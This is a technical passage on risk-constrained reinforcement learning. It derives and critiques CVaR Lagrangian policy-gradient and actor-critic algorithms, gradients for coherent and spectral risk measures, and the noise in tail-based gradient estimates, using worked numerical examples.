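Dynamic programming on the augmented state finds the policy with the lowest CVaR, but it needs a known model and a problem small enough to tabulate. Chow and colleagues gave up the global optimum to learn from sampled episodes. They proposed a policy-gradient algorithm, which updates after a batch of complete episodes, and actor-critic algorithms, which can update after every step.

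### The Lagrangian and its three gradients

Chow and colleagues treat the objective as a cost too. Let G be a total that the agent should keep low on average, such as travel time, and let C be the cumulative cost under the CVaR limit. Setting G = −R recovers the problem of maximising mean reward. They replace CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and put a price λ on exceeding the limit:

$$L(\nu,\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[G]+\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]-\beta\Big).$$

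The algorithm changes ν and θ to lower L and changes λ to raise it. It therefore needs three gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\nu}=\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{P}_\theta(C\ge\nu)}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\Big(G+\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\max(C-\nu,0)\Big)\,z\Big],\qquad z=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda}=\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]-\beta.$$

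The first is λ times the slope of the function F from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. If some episodes cost exactly ν, this is one of several valid subgradients. The second applies the score-function formula to the objective cost plus the weighted overrun. The third is the amount by which F(ν) exceeds the limit.

Each gradient is a mean or a probability, so the average over a batch of N episodes is an unbiased estimate of it for any N. This holds because ν is fixed before the agent runs the batch. Estimating VaR from the same batch and using it in place of ν would introduce bias.

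In each iteration, the agent runs N episodes, and the algorithm subtracts multiples of the first two estimates from ν and θ, respectively, and adds a multiple of the third to λ. It keeps each parameter within a preset range. If λ settles at its upper limit, the algorithm doubles that limit and runs again.

### One iteration by hand

Suppose a delivery robot chooses a fast or a slow route at the start of each episode. G is the travel time in minutes and C is the damage to the cargo. The policy has one parameter θ and takes the fast route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this probability is one half, and z is 0.5 for the fast route and −0.5 for the slow one.

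Let ε = 0.4 and β = 60, and suppose that ν is currently 15 and λ is 1. The robot runs five episodes:

| Route | Time G | Damage C | Overrun at ν = 15 | G + 2.5 × overrun | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −0.5 |
| slow | 28 | 10 | 0 | 28 | −0.5 |
| slow | 25 | 20 | 5 | 37.5 | −0.5 |
| fast | 20 | 60 | 45 | 132.5 | 0.5 |
| fast | 15 | 100 | 85 | 227.5 | 0.5 |

With step sizes of 4 for ν, 0.02 for θ and 0.002 for λ, the updates are:

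1. Three of the five episodes cost at least 15, a share of 0.6. The gradient for ν is 1 − 0.6/0.4 = −0.5, so ν rises by 2 to 17.
2. The product of the last two columns averages 26.45, so θ falls by 0.529. The probability of the fast route drops from 50% to 37%.
3. The average overrun is 27, so F(15) = 15 + 2.5 × 27 = 82.5. This is 22.5 above the limit, and λ rises by 0.045 to 1.045.

Without the constraint, the weights would be the travel times alone. The average in step 2 would be −4.8, and the update would make the fast route more likely.

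The CVaR of this sample is 80, the average cost of the two worst episodes. At ν = 15, F exceeds it by 2.5. If later batches had the same costs, ν would soon pass 20. Exactly 40% of episodes would then cost at least ν, so ν would stop moving and F would equal 80.

### Why ν moves fastest and λ slowest

The policy update depends on ν being close to VaR. If ν were 150 in the example, no episode would have an overrun, and damage would not affect the update. If ν were far below zero, every episode would have one, and the update would penalise average damage instead of the tail. At ν = VaR, the update follows the gradient of the mean objective plus λ times CVaR. VaR shifts whenever the policy changes, so ν has to adjust faster than θ.

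λ moves more slowly than θ, as in other Lagrangian methods, so that it responds only to the violation that remains once the policy has adapted to the current price.

The step sizes enforce this order. Write $\zeta_\nu(k)$, $\zeta_\theta(k)$ and $\zeta_\lambda(k)$ for the step sizes at iteration k. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that the parameter can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out. In addition,

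$$\frac{\zeta_\lambda(k)}{\zeta_\theta(k)}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\zeta_\theta(k)}{\zeta_\nu(k)}\to 0.$$

A slower parameter eventually barely changes relative to a faster one. In the proof, we can therefore treat θ and λ as constants when analysing ν, and λ as a constant when analysing θ.

These conditions apply only in the limit, and a real run may end long before they take hold. In an early experiment, Chow and Ghavamzadeh used step sizes of 0.01/i^0.55 for ν, 0.05/i^0.8 for θ and 0.1/i for λ at iteration i. The step size for λ starts at ten times that for ν, and the three reach the required order only after iteration 625. The run lasted 1,000 iterations, and by then the step size for ν was only about twice that for λ. The parameters have different units, so these sizes are not strictly comparable, but they were hardly as widely separated as the proof assumes.

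### What the convergence theorem covers

Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded costs and a fixed maximum episode length. They also assume that the action probabilities vary smoothly with θ and that at least one policy has a CVaR strictly below the limit.

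The proof approximates the noisy updates by differential equations, which they follow more and more closely as the step sizes shrink. It has four main steps:

1. For fixed θ and λ, L is convex in ν, so ν moves to a minimum.
2. With ν at its minimum, θ moves downhill on L until it reaches a point where the gradient is zero or the edge of its range blocks further descent.
3. With ν and θ both settled, λ moves uphill. A result from economics, the envelope theorem, shows that the slope used in the update is also the slope of L after ν and θ have readjusted to λ.
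4. If λ settles below its ceiling, then F(ν) is at most β, and λ times (F(ν) − β) is zero. The final point is then a local saddle point, which implies that the policy is locally optimal.

Step 2 of the proof finds a stationary point, which could be a saddle in θ rather than a minimum. To rule out a saddle, the proof supposes that a better point exists nearby and starts the differential equation there. It then assumes that this path leads back to the same stationary point, which is not true in general.

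Step 4 depends on λ staying below its ceiling. In the earlier example, where the agent was stuck above its CVaR limit, λ would reach every new ceiling and the algorithm would never finish. This can happen even if we assume that some policy meets the limit, because that policy may be far from where the search begins.

Even where the theorem holds, a local optimum may be much worse than the best policy. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh knew of none for algorithms with several timescales, even those that ignore risk.

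It also does not guarantee safety during training, because λ rises only after the agent has run episodes that break the limit. The robot in the example damaged cargo at a CVaR of 80 before learning that it should stay below 60. This kind of training therefore belongs in a simulator, unless the designer can tolerate the violations.

### The actor-critic versions

The policy-gradient update weights every action in an episode equally, regardless of which action caused the cost, so the gradient is noisy, especially when episodes are long. An actor-critic algorithm evaluates each action separately. Its critic learns a value function V, which estimates the total future cost from each state, and its actor uses V to adjust the policy.

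The critic works with Bäuerle and Ott's augmented state (s, b), in which the remaining allowance b starts at ν. At each step the agent incurs the objective cost g(s, a) as usual. When the episode ends, it also incurs a penalty for overspending:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\max(-b,0).$$

After T steps, b equals (ν − C)/γ^T, so discounting the penalty by γ^T gives (λ/ε) max(C − ν, 0), the same weighted overrun as before. In the robot's last episode, without discounting, the allowance b falls from 15 to −85 and the penalty is 2.5 × 85 = 212.5. For any fixed ν and λ, the constrained problem is now an ordinary problem of minimising a mean cost.

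Chow and colleagues use a linear critic, V(s, b) = v·φ(s, b), where φ is a fixed list of features and v is a list of weights. After each step, the critic calculates the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta=g(s,a)+\gamma V(s',b')-V(s,b).$$

A positive δ means that the step led to a higher cost than V predicted. The critic adds a multiple of δφ(s, b) to v, which raises its estimate for that state. The actor subtracts a multiple of δ∇log π(a | s, b) from θ, which makes the action less likely. The critic has to track changes in all the other parameters, so it is updated on a fourth timescale, faster than the other three.

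There are two ways to update ν. The incremental version does so at every step, using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that estimates a slope from two slightly shifted values. It asks the critic how the cost from the initial state s₀ would change if the starting allowance were a little higher or lower:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\nu}\approx\lambda+\frac{V(s_0,\nu+\Delta)-V(s_0,\nu-\Delta)}{2\Delta}.$$

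In the robot example with Δ = 1, the average priced overrun is 66 at ν = 16 and 69 at ν = 14. An accurate critic would give 1 + (66 − 69)/2 = −0.5, the same as the direct calculation.

The other version checks at the end of each episode whether the agent has used up its allowance. At ε = 0.05, ν rises by 19λ times the step size if it has, and falls by λ times the step size if it has not. These changes balance when the agent uses up its allowance in one episode out of 20.

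The update of λ is less smooth because the overrun enters its gradient estimate only at the last step of an episode. Until then the estimate is just ν − β, so when ν is below the limit β, λ drifts down during the episode and jumps up at the end if there is an overrun. Chow and Ghavamzadeh had tried to fix this with a second critic that estimates the overrun alone, so that λ can respond at every step. The longer paper dropped this critic because it adds approximation error and slows convergence.

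Chow and colleagues also prove almost sure convergence to a locally optimal policy for the actor-critic algorithms, but under stronger assumptions. The critic's error must vanish, which is impossible for a linear critic unless its features can represent the true values. In the SPSA version, the error must vanish faster than Δ, because dividing by 2Δ magnifies it.

The samples must also come from the discounted occupation measure, which weights step t in proportion to γ^t. Under ordinary sampling, an agent follows its policy and updates after every step, which gives all steps equal weight. At γ = 0.95, however, step 20 should count only 36% as much as the first step. Sampling from the correct distribution can waste data, but Chow and colleagues left a proof for ordinary sampling to future work. They knew of no rigorous proof under ordinary sampling for any discounted actor-critic algorithm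 that uses the score-function method.

Their algorithm for chance constraints, which does not use discounting, avoids the sampling problem. It does not need ν because the threshold is the cost limit, and it applies a final penalty of λ whenever the cost reaches that limit. They sketch a convergence proof for ordinary episodes, but the proof still requires the critic's error to vanish.

### An earlier algorithm with a separate CVaR estimate

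Prashanth's algorithm for the same type of constraint also has four timescales, but it has no critic. After every episode, it updates a running estimate of VaR on the fastest timescale, then a running estimate of CVaR, the policy and λ on successively slower ones. The λ update compares the CVaR estimate directly with the limit.

The VaR update is the ν update of Chow and colleagues without the factor λ. In their version, ν stops changing when λ is zero. This does little harm, because F(ν) is never below CVaR, so an outdated ν can only overstate the violation. If F(ν) exceeds the limit, λ rises and ν starts changing again.

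A second version estimates everything from batches of episodes and updates only the policy and λ on separate timescales. The batches must keep growing because a fixed batch size would leave a permanent bias in the CVaR estimates. Prashanth outlines convergence proofs for both versions but reports no experiments.

The CVaR gradient formula of Tamar and colleagues, on which the algorithm is based, is a better starting point for an implementation than the printed pseudocode, which omits the factor 1/ε and uses a running average of costs in place of the episode's own cost. The missing factor only means that λ has to converge to a value 1/ε times higher. The running average is a more serious error because average cost is usually below VaR, which would reverse the sign of the update and make costly episodes more likely.

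### The optimal stopping experiment

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated buyer who must purchase an item within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. The buyer can accept the current price or pay 0.1 to wait, and the discount factor is 0.95. The objective and the constraint both use total cost, whose CVaR at α = 0.95 must not exceed 3. The chance-constrained versions instead require the cost to stay below 3 with probability at least 0.95.

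The policy-gradient algorithms used 500,000 episodes per batch, so about 25,000 fell in the tail. That is far more than most applications could supply, and the experiment therefore doesn't show how the method copes with few tail samples. After training, 10,000 further episodes for each policy gave these results:

| Method | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
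| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint (SPSA) | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint (end of episode) | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All three CVaR-constrained policies meet the limit, but they have higher means than their unconstrained counterparts. The increase is 19% for the SPSA actor-critic and 70% for the policy gradient. The choice between the two ways of updating ν makes little difference.

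The description of the experiment has errors. It defines the purchase cost as the larger of the current price and 5, which would make the mean of 1.177 impossible even with discounting. The smaller of the two would fit the results. The policy learned by the CVaR-constrained policy gradient has a cost of almost exactly 2 in every episode, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Waiting makes the price random, so this policy must nearly always buy at once, which implies a starting price of 2, not the stated 1.

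### Slack in the constraint

The CVaR limit was 3, but the constrained policies had CVaRs of only 2.0 to 2.2. Their average performance was worse than the limit required, especially for the policy that buys at once. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and note that other experiments with constrained policies had the same problem.

If training reached a local saddle point, as in the convergence theorem, then λ times the slack is zero, so a policy with slack must have λ = 0 and be a local optimum for the mean cost alone. A policy that buys at once could be such an optimum. A high λ early in training could push the buyer to stop waiting, after which almost no episodes would show that waiting is cheaper on average. When λ later fell, the policy gradient would be too small to bring waiting back. Training may also have stopped before λ reached zero.

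They suggest mixing the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one until CVaR reaches the limit, and argue that this works because CVaR is convex. But CVaR is concave when an agent chooses at random between policies. Interpolating between CVaRs of 2.000 and 4.464 gives the risk-neutral policy 41% of episodes. The mixture's true CVaR would be at least 3, and higher if the risk-neutral policy also has costs above 2 outside its worst 5%. A smaller share would meet the limit and still lower the mean, but the designer has to find it by simulation.

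### The chance-constrained actor-critic

The actor-critic with a chance constraint meets its requirement, with a VaR of 2.3 against a limit of 3. But its CVaR is 4.006, compared with 3.331 for the unconstrained actor-critic, so its worst episodes have higher costs on average. This looks like the behavior that Basak and Shapiro predicted for investors under a VaR limit.

But the evidence for that explanation is weak. The SPSA policy also satisfies the chance constraint, with a VaR of 1.283, and has a much lower mean. So the chance-constrained actor-critic failed to find a good solution to its own problem, and its heavy tail may just be due to poor optimisation. The policy gradient with a chance constraint has a CVaR of only 2.058. The result shows that a chance constraint permits a worse tail, but doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

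Chow and Ghavamzadeh had run a similar experiment with 100 episodes per batch, α = 0.9, smaller price changes and a tighter constraint. With a limit of 1.9, the policy gradient lowered CVaR from 2.09 to 1.76 and raised the mean from 0.88 to 1.11. With a limit of 2.5, the SPSA actor-critic lowered CVaR from 2.65 to 2.39 and barely changed the mean. But the starting price was 1, so a buyer who always accepts it has a mean and a CVaR of 1. This is better on both measures than every constrained policy in the experiment, which illustrates how far a local optimum can be from the best policy.

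### The advertising experiment

Chow and colleagues also trained an agent to choose among four classes of advertisement over 15 visits by the same user. They used a simulator that Adobe had built based on data from a large company's website. The agent maximised discounted clicks, subject to the worst 5% of users averaging at least 0.12 discounted clicks.

| Method | Mean clicks | Reported tail average |
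|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 0.396 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 0.581 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 0.137 |

Both constrained policies narrowly meet the limit, but the actor-critic loses more than half of its clicks in doing so. The last column cannot be the average for the worst 5% of users, because that average would be 0. A single click is worth at least 0.98¹⁴ = 0.75 after discounting, so with a mean of 0.287, more than 60% of users never click. The figures are consistent with an average over the worst 95% of users, which leaves out only the most active 5%. If so, the constraint made the agent rely less on a few heavy clickers, and the experiment provides little evidence about controlling rare bad outcomes.

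## Gradient methods for other coherent and spectral risk measures

The CVaR algorithms rely on a formula with a single threshold ν. A designer who wants to weight the tail differently, for instance by counting the worst 1% of episodes more heavily than the next 4%, needs a gradient for another risk measure. In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) derived one for every coherent measure whose risk envelope can be described explicitly by smooth constraints.

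### The gradient under the worst reweighting

A coherent risk measure is the highest expected cost an adversary can produce by reweighting episodes within the risk envelope. Let ξ(ω) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of episode ω. The gradient method first finds the factors ξ* that maximize expected cost, then applies the score-function method with each episode ω weighted by ξ*(ω).

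The delivery robot's five episodes had damage of 0, 10, 20, 60 and 100. The worst factors depend on the measure:

| Damage | CVaR, α = 0.6 | Half mean, half CVaR | Mean-semideviation, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.54 |
| Reweighted mean | 80 | 59 | 67.4 |

When the policy changes, the adversary's best response changes too. By the envelope theorem, this response has no first-order effect on the maximum, so ξ* can stay fixed while we differentiate. But the new policy may also change which factors the envelope allows, and Lagrange multipliers account for that. Let ν be the multiplier for the requirement that the new probabilities sum to 1, and let μᵢ be the multipliers for the envelope's other constraints fᵢ. With z again the sum of ∇log π over the episode's actions, the gradient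 is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(C)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\xi^*(C-\nu)\,z\big]-\sum_i\mu_i\,\nabla_\theta f_i(\xi^*,p_\theta).$$

For CVaR, the other constraints are 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/ε. They do not involve the policy, so the sum disappears. The worst factor is 1/ε above VaR and 0 below it, and ν is VaR. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,0)\,z\big],$$

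which is the policy update of the earlier CVaR algorithms once their ν has reached VaR.

Tamar and colleagues write this as a conditional mean over episodes with costs above VaR, and state that it also holds for discrete costs. The two forms agree only if exactly a fraction ε of episodes have costs above VaR. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 250 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p is its only parameter. At α = 0.95 and p = 0.04, CVaR is 5,000p, so its derivative with respect to p is 5,000. The expression above gives this derivative, but the conditional mean gives 6,250.

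Mean-semideviation is their second example. Write m for the mean cost and D for the semideviation, the root mean square of max(C − m, 0). Differentiating directly gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(C)=\nabla m+\frac{\kappa}{D}\Big(\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-m,0)^2z\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-m,0)\big]\nabla m\Big).$$

The published formula lacks the factor ½ because its proof treats the limit on the size of the adversary's factors as independent of the policy. That size is an average over the policy's own episodes, so the limit does depend on the policy. In the one-parameter example with κ = 1, the true slope is 800, but the published formula gives 1,400. The general theorem is unaffected because it includes the missing term.

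For a measure without a known ξ*, the algorithm runs N episodes, solves a convex program for their N factors and multipliers, and inserts the solution into the gradient. The estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows, but it is generally biased at any fixed N because the factors are computed from the same episodes they weight. Some measures need less computation. For example, *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) reports that the gradient for expectiles requires only an optimisation over one number.

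The method minimises risk and finds at best a local optimum, but its gradient also works in the Lagrangian template for constraining risk. Tamar and colleagues extend the theorem to nested measures, where the adversary reweights the transitions out of each state. That version has to sample several next states from every state it visits, which usually requires a simulator.

They tested the mean-semideviation gradient on a choice between three assets, with 10,000 samples per update. Returns on the first two were normal, with means of 1 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 6. The third had a mean of 3, an infinite variance and a minimum return of 1. An agent that maximised the mean minus the lower semideviation chose the third asset. Despite the error in the formula, this choice is correct, since the assets score 0.29, −0.24 and 1.64 on that objective. An agent that subtracted the ordinary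 standard deviation instead chose the first asset, because the standard deviation penalised the third for its very high returns. Yet the third asset is more likely than the first to exceed any given return.

### Reweighting models instead of episodes

The same idea can guard against an inaccurate model of the environment. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, compute a posterior distribution over possible models from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The policy has a loss under each model, such as its mean cost, and the algorithm minimises a coherent risk measure of that loss across models. The gradient is simpler than when the risk is measured across episodes, because the posterior does not depend on the policy. It is the average of the loss gradients under each model, weighted by ξ*.

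Wang and colleagues compared methods on Frozen Lake, a small grid-world benchmark, over 50 random data sets. With five recorded transitions, the policy that minimised CVaR at α = 0.9 had an average cost of 32.85, close to the optimum of 32.50. Minimising the posterior mean gave 33.89, and planning with the single most likely model gave 37.06. With 50 transitions, all three averages were between 32.7 and 33.4. If the loss is a mean cost, the CVaR objective protects against a wrong model but ignores the risk of high costs arising by chance under a correct one. They use CVaR as an objective and do not impose a tail limit.

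### Constraining a spectral measure

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, train policies under limits on spectral measures of the whole episode's cost. If σ(u) is the weight on the quantile at level u, such a measure is

$$\rho_\sigma(C)=\int_0^1\sigma(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

Its dual form is a minimum over increasing convex functions g of the expected value of g(C) plus a constant that depends on g and σ. To make the search finite, Kim and colleagues replace σ with a staircase. Suppose the staircase starts at height h and rises by dⱼ at each level αⱼ. The measure is then a weighted sum of the mean and several CVaRs, and it has one threshold per step:

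$$\rho_\sigma(C)=\min_{\nu_1,\nu_2,\ldots}\ h\,\mathbb{E}[C]+\sum_j d_j\Big((1-\alpha_j)\,\nu_j+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu_j,0)\big]\Big).$$

With h = 0 and a single step of 1/ε, this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

The inner problem is to find the best policy on the augmented state with all thresholds fixed, as for CVaR with a fixed ν. Updates mainly increase reward while every limit holds, but when a limit is broken, they mainly reduce the cost that breaks it. Kim and colleagues prove that, in a tabular problem with a separate parameter for every action in every augmented state, these updates converge to the inner optimum if some policy meets the limits with a margin.

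The outer problem searches over thresholds. A sampler assigns a probability to each candidate set of thresholds and shifts probability towards sets whose policies earn high reward without breaking the limits. If there are finitely many candidates, the sampler converges to the best one.

This division avoids the trap described earlier, in which a local search stayed at a policy with a constant cost of 50 although a risky policy met the CVaR limit of 45. Once the sampler tries ν = 0 and holds it fixed, the left side of the constraint falls steadily as the risky policy becomes more likely, so gradient steps lead to that policy.

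The number of policies can become very large because the proof requires one for every candidate set of thresholds. With 20 possible values per threshold, a CVaR limit needs 20 policies, a spectrum with four thresholds needs 8,855, and three such spectral constraints together need about 7 × 10¹¹. The proven convergence rate for the inner problem is also slow. At γ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, the error bound drops below 1 only after at least four trillion updates, though actual convergence may be much faster.

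The practical version trains one neural network that takes the thresholds as an input. Kim and colleagues tested it at α = 0.75 with five random seeds per task. In four tasks, simulated robots moved to a goal or pressed a button while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 0.025 per step. In two others, a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to follow a target velocity with per-step limits of 0.025 on tilt, 0.025 on body height and 0.4 on foot timing.

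In all six tasks, the method achieved the highest reward among the algorithms that stayed within the limits. WCSAC-Dist achieved more in the four hazard tasks but exceeded the limit. Training on one of these tasks took the method 9 hours 52 minutes. Times for the five other algorithms ranged from 4 hours 44 minutes for CVaR-CPO to 14 hours 18 minutes for WCSAC-Dist.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the method outperformed the others because it is the only one that guarantees optimality. But the guarantee does not cover neural networks, and they also removed the accumulated cost from the networks' inputs to match the other methods. The reported curves show average cost, so a curve below the limit does not establish that the worst quarter of episodes met the limit.

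### What a different spectrum offers

Besides CVaR, with its equal weights across the tail, Kim and colleagues tried the Pow measure, whose weight rises smoothly:

$$\sigma(u)=\frac{u^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}}{1-\alpha}.$$

When 1/ε is a whole number n, the Pow measure is the expected highest cost among n independent episodes. At α = 0.95, n is 20. Policy B, which costs 250 with probability 0.04, has a Pow value of 139. The policy that costs 10,000 with probability 0.001 has a Pow value of 198. Both policies have a CVaR of 200 at this level, so a CVaR limit cannot separate them, but only Policy B meets a Pow limit of 150.

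A designer can also build a steeper spectrum by mixing CVaRs. An equal mix of CVaR at 0.95 and at 0.999 gives 225 for policy B and 5,100 for the other policy. A limit on the mix lets an improvement at one level offset a worse result at the other, which two separate limits would not allow.

Pow's rising weight does not make it stricter than CVaR at the same α. The weight never exceeds 1/ε, so Pow is never above CVaR. But Pow at 0.9 weights the worst 9% or so of episodes more heavily than CVaR at 0.75. Kim and colleagues therefore chose levels that gave similar average costs on one task, and ran 500 episodes with each trained policy. CVaR had the widest gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles of cost. This fits the theory, but only five episodes in each run lie beyond the 99th percentile.

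The staircase approximation also gives too little weight to the extreme tail. For Pow at α = 0.75, σ reaches a maximum of 4, but the five-level approximation stops at 3.42. The general error bound for that approximation is 80% of the largest possible cumulative cost, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) covers spectral measures in both online learning and learning from recorded data. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies spectral risk control to language models.

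### Optimized certainty equivalents

Another way to generalise CVaR is to keep one threshold and change the penalty on the excess. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

$$\rho(C)=\min_\nu\ \nu+\mathbb{E}\big[g(C-\nu)\big].$$

One can read ν as an amount set aside in advance and g as the penalty on the remaining cost. Setting g(x) = max(x, 0)/ε gives CVaR, g(x) = x gives the mean, and an exponential g gives the entropic measure.

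Lee and colleagues apply such measures to the cost of a single step. The step T is random, as if the episode stopped there, and equals t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Their constraint limits the CVaR of $c_T$, the cost of the state and action at step T alone.

For fixed ν, this is an expected-cost constraint with an adjusted step cost of ν + max(c − ν, 0)/ε, so it depends on the policy only through how often the agent visits each state-action pair. Because the achievable visit frequencies form a convex set, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one (no duality gap) under the margin condition described earlier. The agent does not need the accumulated cost in its state.

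Lee and colleagues' constraint depends only on visit frequencies, so it can also fail to distinguish policies with different episode CVaRs. In the earlier two-step example, one policy took a risky action twice or not at all, and another took it exactly once. Their visit frequencies are identical, but their episode CVaRs are 20 and 10.

Longer episodes widen the difference. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, with no discounting. One policy has a cost of 1 at every step in 4% of episodes and no cost in the rest. Another has a cost of 1 at exactly four steps in every episode. In both cases 4% of steps are costly, so the step CVaR at α = 0.95 is 0.8. The episode CVaR is 80 for the first policy and 4 for the second.

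A step limit still gives an indirect bound on the episode. For a given episode, (1 − γ)C is the average of $c_T$ over the random step T. The overrun is a convex function, so the overrun of an average is at most the average overrun. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c_T)}{1-\gamma}.$$

A designer could therefore guarantee an episode limit of β by imposing a step limit of (1 − γ)β, but this can be very conservative. In the 100-step example, where the step limit would be β/100, the policy with a constant total of 4 would violate it unless β were at least 80. A step limit is more natural when the danger lies in a single moment, such as excessive speed.

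Lee and colleagues tested speed limits on four simulated robots, and ν settled near the intended quantile of speed. They also ran four navigation tasks with a tail fraction of 0.3 and a limit of 0, comparing their agent with one trained without constraints:

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, constrained | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
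| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

These results provide little evidence about CVaR itself. The navigation cost is 0 or 1 at each step, so a CVaR limit of 0 allows exactly the same policies as a mean limit of 0. Each figure is also an average over only ten episodes. Ten episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to a quarter of all episodes.

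### Choosing between the methods

| | Tamar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk measures | coherent, with an explicit envelope | spectral | optimized certainty equivalents |
| What they measure | episode total, or nested risk | episode total | cost at a random step |
| Guarantee | gradient estimate converges as the batch grows | global optimum in tabular problems | no duality gap under a margin condition |
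| Main computation | a convex program for each batch | a policy for each set of thresholds | near-complete retraining for each change of λ and ν |

Lee and colleagues prove only that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, which may not be the optimum even though there is no duality gap. Their bound on the number of iterations can grow 256-fold when the error tolerance is halved. Kim and colleagues' method is the most direct fit for a limit on whole episodes, and with CVaR it needs only one threshold per constraint. A richer spectrum needs more thresholds, but it is justified when the designer can say how much worse the most extreme episodes are than the rest of the tail. Tamar and colleagues' gradient is the fallback for coherent measures outside the spectral family, such as mean-semideviation.

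## Why gradients estimated from tail samples are noisy

Every algorithm that limits tail risk must estimate how that risk changes with the policy, but few episodes fall in the tail. Chow and colleagues compensated by using batches of 500,000 episodes. With only a few thousand episodes, the noise in the estimate can be larger than the gradient.

### The variance of the sampled gradient

Suppose the agent runs N episodes with costs C₁, …, C_N, and let zᵢ again be the sum of ∇log π over the actions in episode i. The usual estimate of the CVaR gradient is

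$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(C_i-\hat\nu,0)\,z_i,$$

where ν̂ is the VaR of the batch. To find the variance, first replace ν̂ with the true VaR, ν, and assume that episodes cost more than ν with probability exactly ε. Among those tail episodes, let m be the average of (C − ν)z and let S be the average of its squared length.

1. A term of the sum is nonzero with probability ε, so its mean is εm. Dividing by ε gives m, the true gradient.
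2. The mean squared length of a term is εS, so its variance is εS − ε²‖m‖².
3. Averaging N independent terms divides the variance by N, and the factor 1/ε in front divides it by ε².

Dividing by ‖m‖² gives the relative variance, with R = S/‖m‖²:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|m\|^2}=\frac1N\Big(\frac{R}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon N}.$$

The lower bound holds because R is never below 1. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, only about 20 episodes contribute to the estimate, so even at R = 1 the typical error is 22% of the gradient's length. R is much larger when z points in very different directions from one episode to the next, as it tends to in a network with many parameters. At R = 100, the typical error is 2.2 times the gradient's length.

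The estimated gradient of a mean has relative variance (R − 1)/N, where R is now computed over all episodes. At R = 100 and N = 1,000, its typical error is 31%. The CVaR gradient needs about 50,000 episodes to reach the same error if its R is also 100.

Subtracting a constant from every overrun reduces the noise only a little, although subtracting a constant can make the estimated gradient of a mean much less noisy. If z is about as long in the tail as elsewhere, the subtraction removes at most about a fraction ε of the mean squared length.

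Tamar and colleagues trained their Tetris controller with 1,000 games per update at ε = 0.05, which puts 50 games in the tail. In a second experiment they used 200 games at ε = 0.01, which puts two games in the tail. One of the two sets ν̂ and so has zero overrun, which means the other determines the whole update. They used importance sampling to make bad episodes more frequent in the sample.

The estimate also leaves out good episodes. If the agent happens to try a new route that works well, the episodes that use it get a weight of zero and do nothing to reinforce it. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* calls this "blindness to success", a term from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

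### Indicator, CVaR and Cantelli compared

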